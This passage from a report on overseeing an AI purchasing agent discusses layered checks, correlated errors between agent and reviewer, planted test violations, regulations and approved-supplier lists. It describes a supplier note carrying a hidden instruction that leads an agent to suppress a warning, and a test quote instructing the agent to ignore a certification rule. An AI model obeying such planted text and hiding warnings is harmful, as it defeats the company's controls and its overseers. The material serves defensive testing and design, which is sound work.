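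Adding a different kind of check should help more than adding another model. Ghanem and Al-Bander consider an agent that matches purchase orders, invoices and delivery records. A supplier hides an instruction in a note, and the agent follows it and suppresses a warning. A second agent built on the same model will tend to follow it too. But if the fault is a duplicate invoice with a new payee, ordinary software that compares the three documents will catch it regardless of the note.

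Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how much a second agent adds if each one misses 10% of faults. They estimate that a second agent from the same family would catch only about 10% of the faults the first one missed, and one from a different vendor about 51%. They did not measure either figure. The same-family estimate rests on a guess that 90% of the second agent's misses share a cause with the first agent's, and the different-vendor estimate on Kohli's panel, which judged sentences rather than purchases.

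Ordinary software can share the agent's mistakes too. If the agent and the lookup both read supplier data through a connection that cuts off long files, both will miss a warning on the last page.

### Planting violations

To find out what the checks catch, testers can plant orders that they know to be unlawful in a copy of the purchasing system that can't contact real suppliers. For the purchasing agent, the test set could include:

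- an order from a supplier whose certificate expired yesterday, and another from one whose certificate expires tomorrow;
- the toner purchase in three parts, once under one supplier name and once under three;
- two orders, placed at the same moment, that exceed the daily cap only together;
- a $950 order to which the supplier adds $80 for delivery;
- a quote with a hidden instruction to ignore the certification rule.

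The set also needs lawful orders that resemble violations, such as three small orders that really are unrelated. Otherwise a check that flags everything will get a perfect score.

A small test set gives only a rough estimate of a check's detection rate. If a check catches 18 of 20 planted violations, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 68% to 99%. If it catches 90 of 100, the range narrows to between 82% and 95%. The company therefore needs about 100 cases for each type of violation, because a check that does well on certificates may do badly on split orders. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for software that AI models write and test, also recommends separate results for each type of fault, and measuring again whenever anyone changes or retrains either model.

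For the purchasing agent, testers should also repeat the test after any edit to the prompts, the gate's settings or the register connection. They should hide some of the test cases from the people who write the prompts, who might otherwise adjust the prompts until the known cases pass.

Each layer needs its own score. In normal operation, an order that the lookup blocks never reaches the second model. If the second model stopped working in March, the combined score on certificate violations might still be 95% in June. During tests, the company should run every layer on every case and record each verdict, even after another layer has blocked the order.

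The same approach can show whether the agent and its reviewer make the same mistakes. Suppose testers write 200 cases, each with a tempting but unlawful option. They let the agent choose, and separately ask the reviewing model whether the unlawful option would be acceptable. The results might be:

| | Reviewer catches the violation | Reviewer misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent places the unlawful order | 25 | 35 | 60 |
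| Agent complies | 125 | 15 | 140 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

The reviewer catches 150 of the 200 unlawful options, or 75%. But in real use it only needs to catch the 60 that the agent would choose, and it catches 25 of those, or 42%. If the agent's and reviewer's mistakes were unrelated, it would catch about 45. A reviewer that works well with one agent may work badly with the next, which is a good reason to follow the advice in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and check each pairing of model and judge against known answers.

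Human reviewers need testing as well. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that caused no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a specific fault. The company could occasionally plant a violation in the reviewers' queue and time how long someone takes to reject the order. This would also reveal alerts that go to former employees.

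### What governments and regulators ask for

The best-known legal duties are in the EU's AI Act. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to keep automatic logs, Article 14 covers human oversight, and Article 26 requires companies that use these systems to monitor them. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that the logs don't have to be tamper-evident.

These duties don't apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved the start date for many high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the new date is August 2, 2028. FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, includes employment screening, credit scoring and education among its examples of uses with the 2027 date. It doesn't list ordinary purchasing, so an agent that buys toner probably falls outside these duties, but one that screens freelancers'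 applications may be covered. A company should have its lawyers confirm this for each use.

Singapore's digital services regulator, IMDA, has published guidance specifically for agents. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) lists biased vendor selection in procurement as a risk. It recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, continuous monitoring after launch, and regular audits of whether human oversight still works. Conventus Law's *Singapore introduces new model AI governance framework for agentic AI* adds that the monitoring should include alert thresholds and failsafes. For the purchasing agent, a failsafe could suspend all orders above $1,000 whenever the register is down.

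The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which supervises banks and insurers, has published two relevant documents this year. One is SAFR, a July white paper that proposes checkpoints between every agent decision and its execution, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) says SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect.

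MAS's guidelines of October 7, 2026 do set out supervisory expectations. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that they cover all forms of AI and include controls such as testing, human oversight, monitoring and change management. They take effect in two phases, in October 2027 and October 2028, and MAS plans to consult on further guidance for agents in 2027. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* says firms should consider an AI system's autonomy when assessing risk and guard against discriminatory outcomes.

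A British government toolkit from September 2026 helps public bodies assess their own AI risks. Its suggested measures include keeping logs and having people outside the project team test the system. Ghanem and Al-Bander object that a team could follow both suggestions even if the testers used the same model as the system and an operator could rewrite the logs.

| Document | Status | Single decisions or patterns? |
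|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 14 and 26 | Binding for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | Logs and oversight can serve both; no particular test for patterns |
| IMDA's framework | Guidance for any organisation that uses agents | Both: approval of important actions, and continuous monitoring |
| SAFR | Industry proposal for finance | Single decisions, with records for later review |
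| MAS guidelines | Supervisory expectations for financial firms, from October 2027 | Mainly the system as a whole; finding discriminatory outcomes requires looking at patterns |
| UK toolkit | Self-assessment for public bodies | Neither in particular |

None of them tells a purchasing team how many orders to sample or how large a preference between suppliers is acceptable.

### Monitoring less by allowing less

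Every additional check creates work, even if it catches no violations. The earlier check with a 2% false-alarm rate flagged 198 lawful purchases a month. Five such checks would flag about 950 if their falsealarms were unrelated. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 79 hours instead of 17, and if the checks are gates, those 950 lawful orders would arrive late. Longer queues would probably also make reviewers less careful, as happened with Anthropic's testers.

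The amount of human review an agent needs is also hard to predict from its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of cases from one and 29.6% from the other. More monitoring adds to the privacy problems of stored records. Nian and colleagues argue for much better records but accept that privacy limits what a company can collect and keep. IMDA calls continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale.

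The company can avoid some of this by giving the agent fewer choices. If the agent may buy only from 200 approved suppliers, staff can examine 200 suppliers closely instead of judging 10,000 orders. The purchasing system itself has to enforce the list by refusing any other supplier. *Agent-Native Applications* proposes this kind of arrangement, in which software outside the agent enforces a declared set of permitted actions. It also notes that some decisions aren't worth the cost of running a language model. A standing monthly order for the same office paper, for example, doesn't need an agent.

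Some financial firms are trying similar limits. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* lists agents that make routine payments within preset mandates among industry members' uses of SAFR.

In the worked example, suppose staff decide once for each approved supplier whether its eco-label is equivalent, and this cuts the violations that need judgment from 30 to 15. With the same 70% detection rate, the checks would miss 4.5 of them instead of 9. That is the same reduction as from the better judgment check, and reviewers would also have fewer orders to read.

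A list of approved suppliers has its own weaknesses. It doesn't enforce the daily cap, since the agent can overspend with approved suppliers too. Certificates expire, so the lookup still has to run. If staff approve a supplier by mistake, every order to that supplier passes until someone notices. Favouritism may move from the agent to whoever maintains the list. A new supplier with a better offer also can't win an order until someone has reviewed that supplier.

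The company could let the agent propose a supplier that isn't on the list and have a person decide. It should count these requests, because if they grow to a third of all orders, the list is too short and reviewers will again be judging thousands of purchases a month.
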